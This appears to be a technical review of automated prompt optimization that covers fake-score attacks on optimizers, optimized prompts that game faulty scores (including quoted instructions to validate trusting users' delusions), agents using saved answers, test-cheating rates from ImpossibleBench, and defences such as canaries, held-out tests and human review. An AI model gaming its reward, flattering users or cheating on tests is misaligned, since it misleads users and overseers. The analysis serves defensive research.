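| Attack | Real score used | Highest attack success rate | Increase |
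|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | Helpfulness | 5% | −0.02 |
| Harmful requests only | Correctness | 27% | 0.18 |
| Real score replaced | Harmfulness | 54% | 0.48 |
| Fake scores in the requests | Helpfulness | 30% | 0.23 |
| Fake scores, with 10% of requests from HarmBench | Helpfulness | 18% | 0.10 |
| Fake scores in the requests | Correctness | 56% | 0.48 |
| Fake scores, with the highlighting defence | Helpfulness | 15% | 0.07 |

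The increases compare the starting prompt with the worst prompt at any of 50 steps, because a company might stop the run at any point. They do not show how harmful the highest-scoring prompt would be. Still, an increase of 0.48 is far too large to result from picking the worst step alone.

The highlighting defence marks where each user's request begins and ends, so that the optimizer model can recognize a fake score as part of the request. It cut the increase from 0.23 to 0.07 and returned the average helpfulness score to its level without an attack. Zhao and colleagues did not test the defence with the correctness score, which had made the attack much stronger, or against an attacker who knows the markers and tries to imitate them.

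Whoever controls the feedback can change what the optimizer model writes without editing its instructions. A score comes without an explanation, so the optimizer model has little basis for telling a corrupted score from a genuine one. A company therefore has to protect the source of its scores as carefully as the prompt itself. Customers who can only send requests may still have access to the feedback. In the fake-reward run, the real helpfulness score averaged 0.57, compared with 0.61 without the attack. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a drop could alert an operator, but an operator could easily dismiss so small a difference as ordinary variation.

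## Can a reader tell from an optimized prompt what it will do?

An optimized prompt often states the strategy that the optimizer found, even if that strategy is to game the score. A reader can tell much less from the prompt about how well it will work, and can easily miss a phrase that changes a model's behaviour without describing the change.

### Gaming in plain English

*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) makes the best case for reading prompts. When reinforcement learning teaches a model to game its score, the strategy ends up in the weights, where nobody can read it. GEPA changes only the prompt, so whatever it learns has to go there. Biddulph and Carroll expected it to be written in ordinary language.

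People who look for gaming in a trained model usually read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But some models write no reasoning, or write reasoning that nobody can follow. A model also doesn't need to write down a decision it can make in one step, such as whether to agree with a user. Each chain of thought covers a single input, so reading a thousand of them may not reveal what the model will do with an unusual input. And someone who finds bad reasoning can't directly delete the strategy behind it. A prompt, by contrast, is one text that applies to every input, and a person can edit it.

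Biddulph and Carroll tested the idea in three environments, each with a deliberately faulty score.

| Environment | Task | What the faulty score rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint at a wrong answer | The hinted answer if there is a hint, otherwise the right answer |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who trust AI advice, but not with users who check it |
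| Word Chain | Link words through familiar phrases, then criticize the links | Confident claims that the links are good |

In Targeted Sycophancy, the executor model receives "memories" of a user's past conversations, which show how the user treats advice. In Word Chain, it might produce ROCK, ROLL, DICE, linked by the phrases "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". A judge reads the model's criticism together with the chain and may reject a link because the model admitted a weakness, so the model can lose points for being honest.

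The researchers compared models running on GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning, across a range of gaming rates. They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the gaming strategy and whether the trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought. In all three environments, prompts that caused frequent gaming described the strategy in "a significant majority of cases", while trained models with similar gaming rates mentioned it less consistently. Their summary of the results gives no percentages, so it can be used to rank the two methods but not to estimate how often a prompt would conceal a hack.

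The environments favoured the prompts because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, so the trained models had little reason to mention them. They note that the chain of thought usually reveals gaming in programming tasks, where a model has to plan the exploit. They had also built the loopholes themselves and knew what to look for. A reader without that knowledge might overlook the same strategy. For example, the preamble that Wahi found could pass for a house style unless the reader knew which words the judge preferred.

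### A prompt that sorts users by trust

A non-expert can understand the prompt that GEPA wrote for Targeted Sycophancy. It opens with the aim of maximizing reward through a style that "pivots entirely based on the user's history of trust or skepticism." The first step is to search the user's memories and decide which of two types the user is.

A "Skeptic" is a user who consults doctors or lawyers, cross-checks facts and follows regulations. The executor model should treat a Skeptic's suspicion as a delusion, a stress reaction or a cognitive error, and explain it through psychology. A "Believer" is a user who acts on advice without review or refuses outside opinions. The model should treat a Believer's suspicion as "objectively true" and support it with talk of security reports and quantum technology.

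The prompt includes a sample reply for each type. In the first, the model tells a sceptic that no scientific evidence supports the idea that the tiles are tracking them, and recommends seeing a mental health professional. In the second, it confirms a believer's fear of industrial surveillance, recommends signal-blocking pouches and adds, "You are not paranoid".

Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same score produced reasoning that only sometimes acknowledged disbelief in the user's idea. The reasoning very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to trust, and those mentions were much less clear than the prompt.

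Much of the original prompt is about other things, such as bold type, the greeting and the number of paragraphs. Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that automatically removes passages that don't contribute to the score. The shortened prompt contains little more than the two types of user and the reply for each, so the strategy is easy to see.

Optimized prompts can also reveal what a score rewards. In this environment, they often recommended referring sceptical users to mental health professionals, and the score rewarded suggesting that the user talk to a human. A company could run GEPA on a scoring system before using it to train a model, read the winning prompt and fix any faults it reveals. For instance, a prompt that recommends following hints would show that the training questions contain hints.

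*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* provides an example that nobody planted. In GEPA's long prompt for command-line work, the lesson for a statistics task lists phrases, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL", that the checking program searches for in the output. A reader can see that the prompt contains details of the test, but needs a record of the run to tell whether the agent did the sampling or just printed the phrase.

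### Removing the bad instructions

Since the strategy is in the text, somebody can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll remove the passages that describe gaming and keep the rest, which they call sanitization. They used a language model as the editor, but they think a person could do it because each optimization run produces only one prompt.

Sanitization generally lowered the faulty score, raised true performance, and made the model game the score less often. This makes sense if an optimized prompt mixes useful advice on the task with instructions that exploit the score. Biddulph and Carroll claim that sanitization keeps the legitimate gains. Their summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

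They illustrate the method on the shortened sycophancy prompt, although their experiments did not combine shortening with sanitization. The only two instructions left are to reply that there is no scientific evidence, citing psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and to give professional-sounding advice, such as to seek therapy. The prompt no longer distinguishes between the two types of user, so everyone gets the reply meant for sceptics.

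That is clearly better for users with false beliefs, but it would be a bad rule for a real chat service. Some people who suspect that a device is tracking them are right, and this prompt would steer the model towards attributing their suspicion to stress. The environment was built around false and speculative ideas, so its measure of true performance would probably not reveal the problem. The instructions that remain after the obvious hack is deleted need checking too, because the optimizer also wrote them for a particular score.

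### Phrases that still cause gaming

In a few cases, the sanitizing model removed the main description of the hack but left what Biddulph and Carroll call "remnants". Models running on these prompts still gamed the score, but less than before.

One kind of remnant is an example reply that games the score, which can lead a model to do the same even without an instruction to imitate it. Another remnant, from Hinted MMLU, was the sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script." In some questions the hint was a fake Python script that appeared to grade the model against a particular answer, and the model copied that answer more often when its prompt included this sentence. A reader could recognize the danger only by knowing that such scripts appear in the questions.

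The third remnant, from the sycophancy prompts, was an instruction to use jargon like "Neurological," "Quantum," "Surveillance" and "RFID," which tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. In the full, unsanitized prompt, this list appears among the style rules, far from the rules on whom to agree with, so an editor who deleted only the rules about agreement would leave it in.

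These remnants weaken the argument for readability because they show that a text can cause behaviour it does not describe, even though any change in the executor's behaviour must come from the new text. A list of words can lead the executor to agree with claims without instructing it to, probably because those words often appeared in its training data in writing that takes such claims seriously.

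Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could notice the odd passages and consider whether they are hacks. That seems likely for the grading script, which has no obvious place in a prompt for answering exam questions. It is less likely for a few words of jargon in a long list of style rules. Even a suspicious reader would have to run the prompt with and without the phrase to learn its effect.

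### Habits that the prompt never mentions

A prompt may also omit a hack because the model already uses it without being told. In an early version of Word Chain, the executor model was asked to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism at all, even before optimization. Because it was already avoiding admissions that lowered its score, GEPA had little reason to add an instruction to avoid them. The researchers fixed the environment by asking the model for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

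An optimized prompt shows changes to a model's default behaviour but not the defaults themselves, which stay in the weights. A system whose prompt shows no sign of gaming could therefore still game its score by default. To find out what a score encourages, Biddulph and Carroll suggest starting with a model that does not already game it.

Prompts may also miss strategies that are hard to put into words. In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The researchers narrowed the gap by showing GEPA sample answers from a "teacher", a model already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. This helped even when GEPA received none of the teacher's reasoning. The resulting prompt describes part of what the teacher learned, so this method offers a way to study a trained model. The prompt does not capture whatever accounts for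 the remaining gap, which may not be harmless.

Biddulph and Carroll also propose training the optimizer model by reinforcement learning to write better prompts, which could make the prompts harder to read. GEPA's prompts are in plain English because an ordinary language model writes them, and the score neither rewards nor penalizes clarity. If an optimizer were trained only to raise the executor's score, nothing in that training would keep its language clear when stranger wording worked better. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect GEPA to produce illegible prompts unless someone specifically trains the optimizer to write them, but ordinary training on the score might be enough.

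### Prompts that work for no visible reason

The older results on short prompts give more reason to doubt that a reader can predict a prompt's effect. A reader could hardly have guessed that near-synonymous phrases tested with OPRO would score so differently, or that Promptbreeder's one-word prompt, "SOLUTION", would beat carefully written instructions.

Both results come from PaLM 2-L. OPRO used the pre-trained version, which continues text, so a phrase helps if good reasoning tends to follow it. "SOLUTION" may have helped because textbooks often put worked answers under that heading. Models trained to follow instructions may depend more on what a prompt means, but the remnants suggest that they still respond to associations.

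Some prompts that work have no readable meaning at all. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models* describes "evil twins", strings that look like nonsense but produce the same behaviour as a normal prompt. The twin of "What are the risks of AI?" is a jumble of English fragments and Cyrillic letters, and the model responds to both with a list of issues with AI. (The jumble does contain "problem", "caused" and "LLM", so a reader might guess the topic.)

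Evil twins show that a prompt can affect a model without being readable, but they are weak evidence about GEPA or OPRO. Programs such as GCG, which also produce random-looking strings, use the model's gradients to choose individual tokens, and nothing in that process favours normal sentences. By contrast, methods such as GEPA have a language model write whole instructions, and Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a completely uninterpretable prompt.

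Prompts written by language models are more often hard to read because they are long and repetitive. *PREFPO*, which introduces an optimizer based on pairwise preferences, reports that existing methods produced prompts 14.7 times their original length or with 34% repeated content. Its optimizer reduced these problems by a factor of three to five, and both people and language models rated its prompts above TextGrad's. Length alone may not be a serious obstacle, since a 20-word prompt that grows to 14.7 times its length still has only about 300 words. The ratings show which prompts the judges preferred, but not whether the judges could predict what a model would do with them.

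Longer prompts can be more informative. Pandey and colleagues read the prompts from their GEPA runs and found that they changed from telling the model what to do to coaching it on how. The final prompts were about twice as long as the first ones and included advice on counting loops in quantum field theory and warnings about common errors in Lean. A specialist could check whether each piece of advice is correct, which nobody can do with "SOLUTION". But whether correct advice raised the score differed from model to model.

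### Do some kinds of edit reliably help?

If readers could predict a prompt's effect from general principles, certain visible changes should help or hurt fairly consistently. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for such patterns in records from optimization runs. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2 runs on 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity, politeness and irrelevant content.

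For each feature and type of task, Gong and Wen compared edits that raised the feature's rating with edits that did not. Let Yᵢ be the change in accuracy after edit i, and let Tᵢ be 1 if the edit raised the rating and 0 otherwise. Their estimate is

Σ wᵢTᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢTᵢ − Σ wᵢ(1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ wᵢ(1 − Tᵢ),

the difference between two weighted averages. The weight wᵢ is larger when the choice of edit was unexpected, given the earlier prompt's length, score and other known properties. This partly corrects for the fact that optimizers make different edits to weak prompts than to strong ones.

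The table gives some of the estimates, in percentage points. The sequential tasks include joining the last letters of several words, and the multi-step tasks require combining several facts.

| What the edit increased | Common sense | Maths | Logic | Multi-step questions | Sequential tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or redundant content | +3.2 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.7 | −6.0 |
| Requests for the model to monitor its reasoning | −1.9 | −2.9 | +1.9 | −1.9 | +6.2 |
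| Worked examples | 0.0 | +1.7 | −1.7 | +3.3 | −4.4 |
| Clarity | −0.6 | −6.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

Gong and Wen ran 60 such comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and two remained so after a correction for the number of tests: the −6.0 for irrelevant content and the +6.2 for self-monitoring, both on sequential tasks. Many of the other estimates changed sign between task types.

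The paper's abstract describes it as a robust finding that complex edits reduce accuracy on mathematics, but by the paper's own standard that pattern is only exploratory. Accuracy on the maths benchmarks also averaged 97% before any edits, so edits could lower it far more than they could raise it. This may explain the strange result that clearer prompts did worse.

These figures cannot establish that any kind of edit causes a gain, because optimizers often change several features at once and, after a prompt has failed, tend to add advice about reasoning. GPT-4o's ratings are also imprecise. They matched simple text measurements in only 7 of the 19 cases where Gong and Wen expected a match. Still, the results give little support to general rules such as "clearer prompts score higher". To predict what a new prompt will do, a reader would need to know the task well, and even then could easily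 get the direction of the effect wrong.

However, predicting a score is harder than predicting a specific behaviour. Anyone who reads the sycophancy prompt can guess how the model will treat a trusting user, but not whether it will score 60% or 80%. No published experiment seems to have asked people to read optimized prompts and predict such behaviour. An experiment could give one group the prompt and another only a description of the task, then compare both groups' predictions with the model's actual responses to particular inputs. The first group's advantage would measure how much reading the prompt helps. The test should include prompts with remnants, and the readers should not know in advance which hacks to look for.

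### What only a run can settle

A reader can see what a prompt contains, such as a stated strategy for gaming the score, a passage copied from the test cases, or a new permission (for example, to issue refunds without approval). By comparing the prompt with its previous version, a reader can also find rules that the optimizer deleted.

Reading a prompt is better than testing it for finding rules that rarely apply. Suppose the ticket company's prompt contains a special rule for customers who never question a bill. A reader will find the rule, but tests can easily miss it because they may not include a ticket from such a customer. If a prompt handles 30 randomly chosen tickets without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 tickets without a failure.

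A reader has to run the prompt to find out whether the model will follow it. A careful reader of the AppWorld prompts could have spotted the conflict between the old credential rules and the new instruction to use the logins, but could not have known that it would mislead Qwen3-30B and not DeepSeek.

Reading a prompt can also suggest problems that don't occur. The answer key in the research agent's prompts looked like an attempt to cheat but didn't increase the number of correct answers, and the simulated shop assistant kept asking for confirmation even without the rule that required it.

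## Which automatic checks catch a gamed prompt?

Automatic checks can catch many gamed prompts, but each check detects only certain faults. Testing on new cases exposes prompts overfitted to the old ones, and scoring with a different measure exposes prompts that exploit the original judge. Simple programs can find copied answers, broken output formats and new permissions in an edit's text. Combining checks does not help if every measure contains the same mistake.

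### New cases, same score

A company should set its held-out cases aside before the first round and keep the same ones for the whole run. The optimizer model must never receive these cases, their answers or comments on why a prompt failed them, because it could copy any of this into the next prompt. Wahi's PROCTOR system, built in response to the scoring failures described earlier, records only the share of held-out cases passed and never opens the individual failures. Using that share to decide when to stop the loop still leaks some information about the cases, so Wahi recommends another untouched set for the final test once the first has been used in development.

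The held-out cases should also come from different source material than the training cases. Lumer and colleagues grouped their questions by source article and put each group in a single set. If the ticket company received twenty complaints about one outage and spread them across its sets, a detail memorized from the training tickets could raise the held-out score too.

Suppose the company now tests its old and new prompts on 100 held-out tickets.

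| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 75 | 5 |
| Old prompt wrong | 12 | 8 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 87%. The 83 tickets on which both prompts were right or both were wrong say nothing about which prompt is better. On the other 17, the new prompt fixes 12 and breaks 5. If the prompts were equally good, each changed ticket would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction:

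p = 2 × [C(17,0) + C(17,1) + … + C(17,5)] / 2¹⁷ = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14.

Two equally good prompts would differ by this much about one time in seven. The 95% range for the true gain is about −1 to +15 points.

The company should keep using the old prompt for now and compare both prompts on new tickets. It should decide how many tickets to test before starting, because adding a few at a time until p falls below 0.05 would make a false positive more likely. If the new prompt fixes 12% of tickets and breaks 5%, about 300 new tickets would give roughly an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

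An engineer should also read the five broken tickets, since one wrongly issued refund may cost more than several misfiled complaints. But if the engineer passes those tickets to the optimizer model, they become training cases, and the company needs new held-out tickets to replace them.

The same kind of comparison can be decisive with more cases. On Lumer and colleagues' 500 test questions, the optimized prompts scored higher on 287 and lower on 147, a split far too uneven to be luck. The optimized prompts were clearly better on average, but they still scored lower on nearly 30% of the questions.

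Held-out testing cannot detect a fault in the score itself. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes an extreme case in which researchers ran SkillOpt on malicious tasks and counted completing the harmful objective as success. An edit that makes the agent better at causing harm can then pass SkillOpt's validation test and enter the skill document used for every later task.

### A different measure

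Catching a prompt that exploits its judge requires a second way of assessing the outputs. In Wahi's vocabulary case, a loop that also tracked the agent's precision in finding defects would have exposed the false gain.

The second measure can be another judge. The agent and judges in Lumer and colleagues' study were all OpenAI models, so the researchers rescored some outputs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On 12 questions, the gain was 0.129 with Claude and 0.069 with the usual judges. The improvement therefore probably isn't explained by OpenAI's models favouring each other, although 12 questions are too few to measure the size of the gain.

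One of the researchers also checked citations without knowing the judge's verdicts. The usual judge agreed with the researcher on 36 of 45 decisions about whether a source supported a claim. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge accepted a source that was on the right topic but did not support the claim. Claude agreed with the researcher just as often as the usual judge did, so a judge from another company is not necessarily more accurate.

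New cases and new judges are both needed, because a biased judge will apply the same bias to new cases, and a second judge can give full marks to an answer that the prompt has memorized. Wahi also warns that several judges may share a preference, such as one for long answers or familiar phrases. If the loop repeatedly optimizes against all of them, it can find that preference. At least one measure should therefore stay out of the loop.

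Quantities that the score leaves out are also worth measuring. Lumer and colleagues' score did not include token use, and their agent used about 32% more tokens per question with the optimized prompts, mostly because it retrieved more material.

### Checks on the text of an edit

A program can examine an edit before anyone runs it, at almost no cost.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
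| Parse the prompt and confirm that the required output format is unchanged | Edits that would make answers unreadable to the scoring program | Wrong answers in the right format |
| Limit the edits and examples in each round | Sudden rewrites and bulk copying of cases | A short harmful edit, or copying spread over many rounds |
| Search for instructions to open files, browse or run commands | Known phrases that could lead an agent to saved answers | The same instruction in unfamiliar words |
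| Search for text copied from cases or answers | Answer keys | Paraphrased answers, and phrases that exploit a judge |
| Lock certain passages | Deletion or rewording of a safety rule | A new instruction elsewhere that contradicts the rule |

PROCTOR normally allows two edits to instructions and one new example per round. Wahi points out that one edit can replace a large block of text and that small edits can add up to a large change over many rounds. The program should therefore also track the prompt's total length and cumulative changes.

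The evidence that such limits lead to better prompts is weak. In Yang, Gong and colleagues' tests of SkillOpt, a limit of four edits per step gave 77.5% on spreadsheet tasks and 61.3% on advanced mathematics, compared with 75.7% and 57.3% without a limit. But in another of their tests, what appears to be the same limit of four gave 56.5% on the mathematics, while a limit of 16 gave 65.3%. Chance differences between runs could explain the whole effect.

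PROCTOR's reviewing model checks for copied text by looking for passages of about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. This would probably have caught the answer keys in Lumer and colleagues' prompts, which repeated training questions word for word. *SkillNEO* (2026) describes another optimizer for agent skills, which uses a program to search edits for exact five-word sequences and distinctive names from the evaluator's private answers. When the program rejects an edit, its message to the model that wrote the edit leaves out the matching words, which would reveal part of the answer. The program also removes known answers from the evaluator's comments before the model reads them.

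A search for copied text can't show whether a specific rule is legitimate. In Wahi's example, a maximum contract length is a sound rule if it comes from a published standard, but the optimizer model might have guessed the same number from three failed cases. The two rules could be identical, so checking the rule requires knowing where the number came from.

Locking passages of the prompt prevents the most obvious loss of a safety rule, in which the optimizer deletes or changes it. The rule belongs in a part of the prompt that no model in the loop can change. SkillOpt's protected section does not meet this requirement, because the optimizer model writes it. The AppWorld prompts described earlier show that even an intact rule can lose its effect when the optimizer adds a conflicting instruction.

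### Canary cases

A canary case is a test case that no honest answer can pass, so a pass suggests that the system has found the answers or that something else is wrong. The contract case about the full stop worked this way by accident, and Wahi now plants such cases deliberately. They can reveal a leak even if nobody knows how the agent found the answers.

Canaries must stay out of the ordinary score and away from the optimizer model. Otherwise the optimizer may treat an honest failure on a canary as a mistake and write the absurd answer into the prompt as a rule. Wahi also cautions that a pass can result from coincidence, an ambiguous case or a bug in the scoring program. A pass should therefore lead to an investigation before anyone concludes that the prompt is cheating.

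*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applies the same principle to coding tasks. The researchers altered tests to contradict a written specification, for example by changing the expected result of a function from 2 to 3, and told the models to follow the specification. A model could then pass all the tests only by breaking its instructions. When the researchers changed one expected value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real software projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which are short programming problems.

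These figures show how many canaries a test suite might need. If a system cheats on a share c of cases, independently each time, then k canaries catch it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

At GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench, two canaries would catch it 94% of the time. At its cheating rate on LiveCodeBench, 79 canaries would be needed for a 90% chance of catching it. Wahi suggests one canary per suite, which is enough when agents copy every answer from a saved file but not when they cheat only occasionally.

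Canaries need testing too. Zhong and colleagues ran their altered SWE-bench tests against the known correct solution and against a submission that changed nothing. They removed 8.8% of the single-value alterations because one of these two submissions passed. Otherwise, they would have counted some honest solutions as cheating.

Removing the opportunity to cheat is better where possible. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Read-only access to the tests avoided most of that loss but still allowed tricks such as special code for the tested inputs. Letting models stop and ask for human help also worked well for some of them. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

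A canary for leaked answers won't reveal that a judge favors certain words. To find that bias, a company can send the judge worthless answers and see which ones it accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) audits judges this way before using them in reinforcement learning. Its test answers include a fake verdict, a fake system notice, and a bare claim to be correct. Such an audit can find a loophole before the optimizer does, but only if it includes a test for that loophole.

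### Separating the writer from the installer

PROCTOR combines several of these checks and divides the work so that no model can both write an edit and put it into use. One round goes as follows:

1. The Critic, a language model, reads the current prompt and the failed training cases. It diagnoses the problem but may not suggest new wording.
2. The Optimizer, another model call, writes an edit based on the diagnosis.
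3. The Orchestrator, an agent that controls the files and runs the tests, applies the automatic text checks.
4. The Teacher, a third model call, reviews the edit for faults such as memorized cases or instructions that the executor cannot follow.
5. The Orchestrator installs the edit and reruns the training cases. It restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher have no tools and cannot open files, so they can't find saved answers or change the scoring program. But a bad edit can still get through if it looks reasonable to the Teacher and raises the score. All the models come from one family, so the Teacher may miss the same flaws as the Optimizer.

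Wahi writes the acceptance rule in two parts. Let S be the current prompt, p an edit, and S ⊕ p the edited prompt. M(p) is 1 if the edit passes every automatic text check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The Orchestrator installs the edit only if

M(p) × T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

The Teacher cannot override a failed text check. This is sensible because an optimizer can write an edit to persuade a reviewing model, but persuasive wording does not change how many examples a program counts.

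The second condition is too weak because it leaves out the held-out score. If training results improve and held-out results do not, the program only records a warning, so a prompt overfitted to its training cases can stay in use. The rule also accepts ties, so an edit that deletes an untested privacy instruction can pass. SkillOpt's acceptance test, described earlier, is stricter on both points.

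#### The rejection record

Over about fifty rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals.

| Cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the executor model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rating rules | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary case by using saved answers | 1 |

The six edits that lowered the pass rate had passed the text checks and received the Teacher's approval. One cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Running the cases therefore caught more bad edits than any single text check.

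The record probably overstates what the finished system prevented. The two rejections for extra examples occurred because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per round while the program allowed one. The report gives conflicting accounts of whether a human audit or an automatic check caught the placeholder prompt. The canary incident happened in early runs, before Wahi removed the agents' access to files.

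Wahi's best evidence that PROCTOR's improvements carry over to new cases comes from a suite of 100 contracts, with 81 for training and 19 held out. The report's appendix limits held-out sets to eight cases, so this run did not follow the published rule. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. The held-out increase is a net gain of only two cases, and even if the new prompt fixed two and broke none, the sign test would give p = 0.5. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. No check rejected anything during this run, so it provides little evidence of how well the checks work.

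The text checks added very little to the run's token use. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite used about 45 million.

### Can the judge simply be improved?

Wahi also tried to make a judge more reliable by revising its instructions. Over six rounds, Wahi compared the judge's ratings of 54 code directories, on a scale from 1 to 5, with reference ratings. The table converts the percentages to numbers of directories.

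| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches, out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Extra steps for checking its reasoning | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for another kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
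| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve exact agreement. In round 6, Wahi left the rubric unchanged and only had the judge write its rationale before its score, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. This is probably because a language model writes its answer in order, so a rationale written after the score can only justify it.

The change takes little effort and is worth trying, but the evidence for it is thin. The judge matched the reference ratings on five more directories than in round 5 and three more than with the original rubric, but each version was run only once. Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to agree with the engineers had rated the other 39, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's tendencies. Wahi later cautioned that the experiment does not show that rewriting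 a rubric is generally ineffective.

Wahi had also tuned the judge on a subset of 15 directories, where it reached 80% agreement, but with the same prompt it reached only 51.9% on the full set. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which is plausible with so few examples. However, the 15 directories appear to be the ones that the engineers rated, so the other reference ratings would have come from a different source, which could also explain the drop. If the judge still matched 12 of those 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Rating more of the directories by hand would help separate the two explanations.

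Even a much better judge could leave the loop open to gaming. If the judge overrates a kind of answer that appears once in a hundred, its average agreement with people hardly changes. But the loop may select a prompt because it makes that kind of answer common.

### Shared mistakes and tiny test sets

None of these checks would reliably have caught Wahi's optimizer deleting tax rules to match wrong labels. The edit added no tool instructions and didn't need to change the output format, and it raised the training score. If the same faulty program had labelled the held-out contracts, the held-out score could have risen too. A second judge that relied on those labels would have approved the change. To find such a mistake, somebody has to check a sample of the labels against the original documents.

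Very small held-out sets miss nearly as much. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case changed the result by 12 to 25 points. An edit that breaks 10% of all cases would break none of the cases in a four-case set about 66% of the time, and none in an eight-case set 43% of the time. With five cases or fewer, the sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 even if every case improves. PROCTOR skips the held-out test for suites with fewer than 20 cases, which include most of Wahi's.

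## Does an optimized prompt need human review before it is used?

A person should approve an optimized prompt before use if the change could give the model new powers, weaken a rule that protects people, or alter how the loop evaluates later changes. For a wording change in a low-stakes task, good tests and an easy way to restore the old prompt are probably enough. This is a judgement about risk and effort, because no published experiment seems to have compared human review with tests alone.

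### The case for approving every change

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system in which experts approve every change that reaches users. The system answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. When an answer fails, a diagnostic program looks for the cause, such as missing documentation, a failed search or a bad prompt, and refers the problem to the team responsible for the faulty component. Software can draft and submit a correction to the documentation, but its account has no permission to install the correction.

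The diagnosis is a good reason to involve people. A prompt optimizer responds to a wrong answer by editing the prompt, but an edit can't replace a manual page that was never written. An expert who knows the documentation can reject the edit and have someone write the page.

Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* gives another reason for human review. Microsoft's developers have seen proposed fixes pass the tests and then make the agent worse on inputs the tests did not cover. In their example, an agent approves an expensive business trip without checking the budget, so a developer adds a rule about cost. The agent then refers every emergency trip to a manager, although it used to handle these correctly. Someone who knows how the company travels might foresee that conflict before a test covers it.

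Neither account measures how many bad prompts reviewers catch. At Argonne, expert-guided changes raised the diagnostic program's agreement with a panel of three experts from 108 to 123 of 150 cases. That is evidence that experts can improve a diagnosis, but spotting a harmful edit is a different skill. No documentation change had completed the approval process when Jiang and colleagues wrote, so how much delay approval adds is also unknown.

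An OPRO run can write 1,600 candidate prompts, but a person needs to review only the winner, because the others never go into service. Reviewer fatigue is a stronger objection when a loop updates prompts continuously. A company with 20 prompts that each change daily would face 7,300 approvals a year, or about 1,200 hours of work at ten minutes each. Nearly all the edits would be harmless, and a reviewer who never finds a problem may start approving them without reading.

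The company can avoid most of this work by letting the loop search for better prompts every day but changing the deployed prompts only once a week, after a person has reviewed that week's best prompts together. This cuts the number of approvals to about 1,000 a year. An improvement may wait a few days, which rarely matters for sorting tickets but could matter when a fault is harming customers. In that case, the company can immediately restore an older, approved prompt.

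Long prompts also make review slower. A reviewer can save time by reading only the changes since the last approved version, but a new sentence may contradict an old one that the comparison doesn't show. Somebody should read the whole prompt before its first use and again after several rounds of edits. If the prompt is too long to read attentively, the company can use the loop to shorten it, since many passages may add nothing to the score.

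### The case for relying on tests

Wahi argues that reading an edit cannot establish what effect it will have, and cites the harmful edits that PROCTOR's reviewer approved. That reviewer was a language model, so its mistakes are weak evidence about people. But people also have trouble predicting a prompt's effect from its text, so a company that relied on human approval alone would install some prompts that a test would have rejected.

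The reliability of a test depends on the rule for accepting a result. *PACE* (2026) treats acceptance as a statistical decision and reports that self-improving agents normally keep a change based on its score alone, without accounting for luck. This omission matters more the longer a loop runs, because every useless edit is another chance to pass by luck.

An ordinary significance test also assumes that the company chose the number of cases in advance. An anytime-valid test stays reliable even if the company checks the result after every case and stops whenever it likes. One standard version works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. For each case that only one of the two prompts gets right, the program multiplies the stake by 1.5 if it was the new prompt and by 0.5 if it was the old one. If the prompts are equally good, the stake stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches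 20 is at most 1 in 20.

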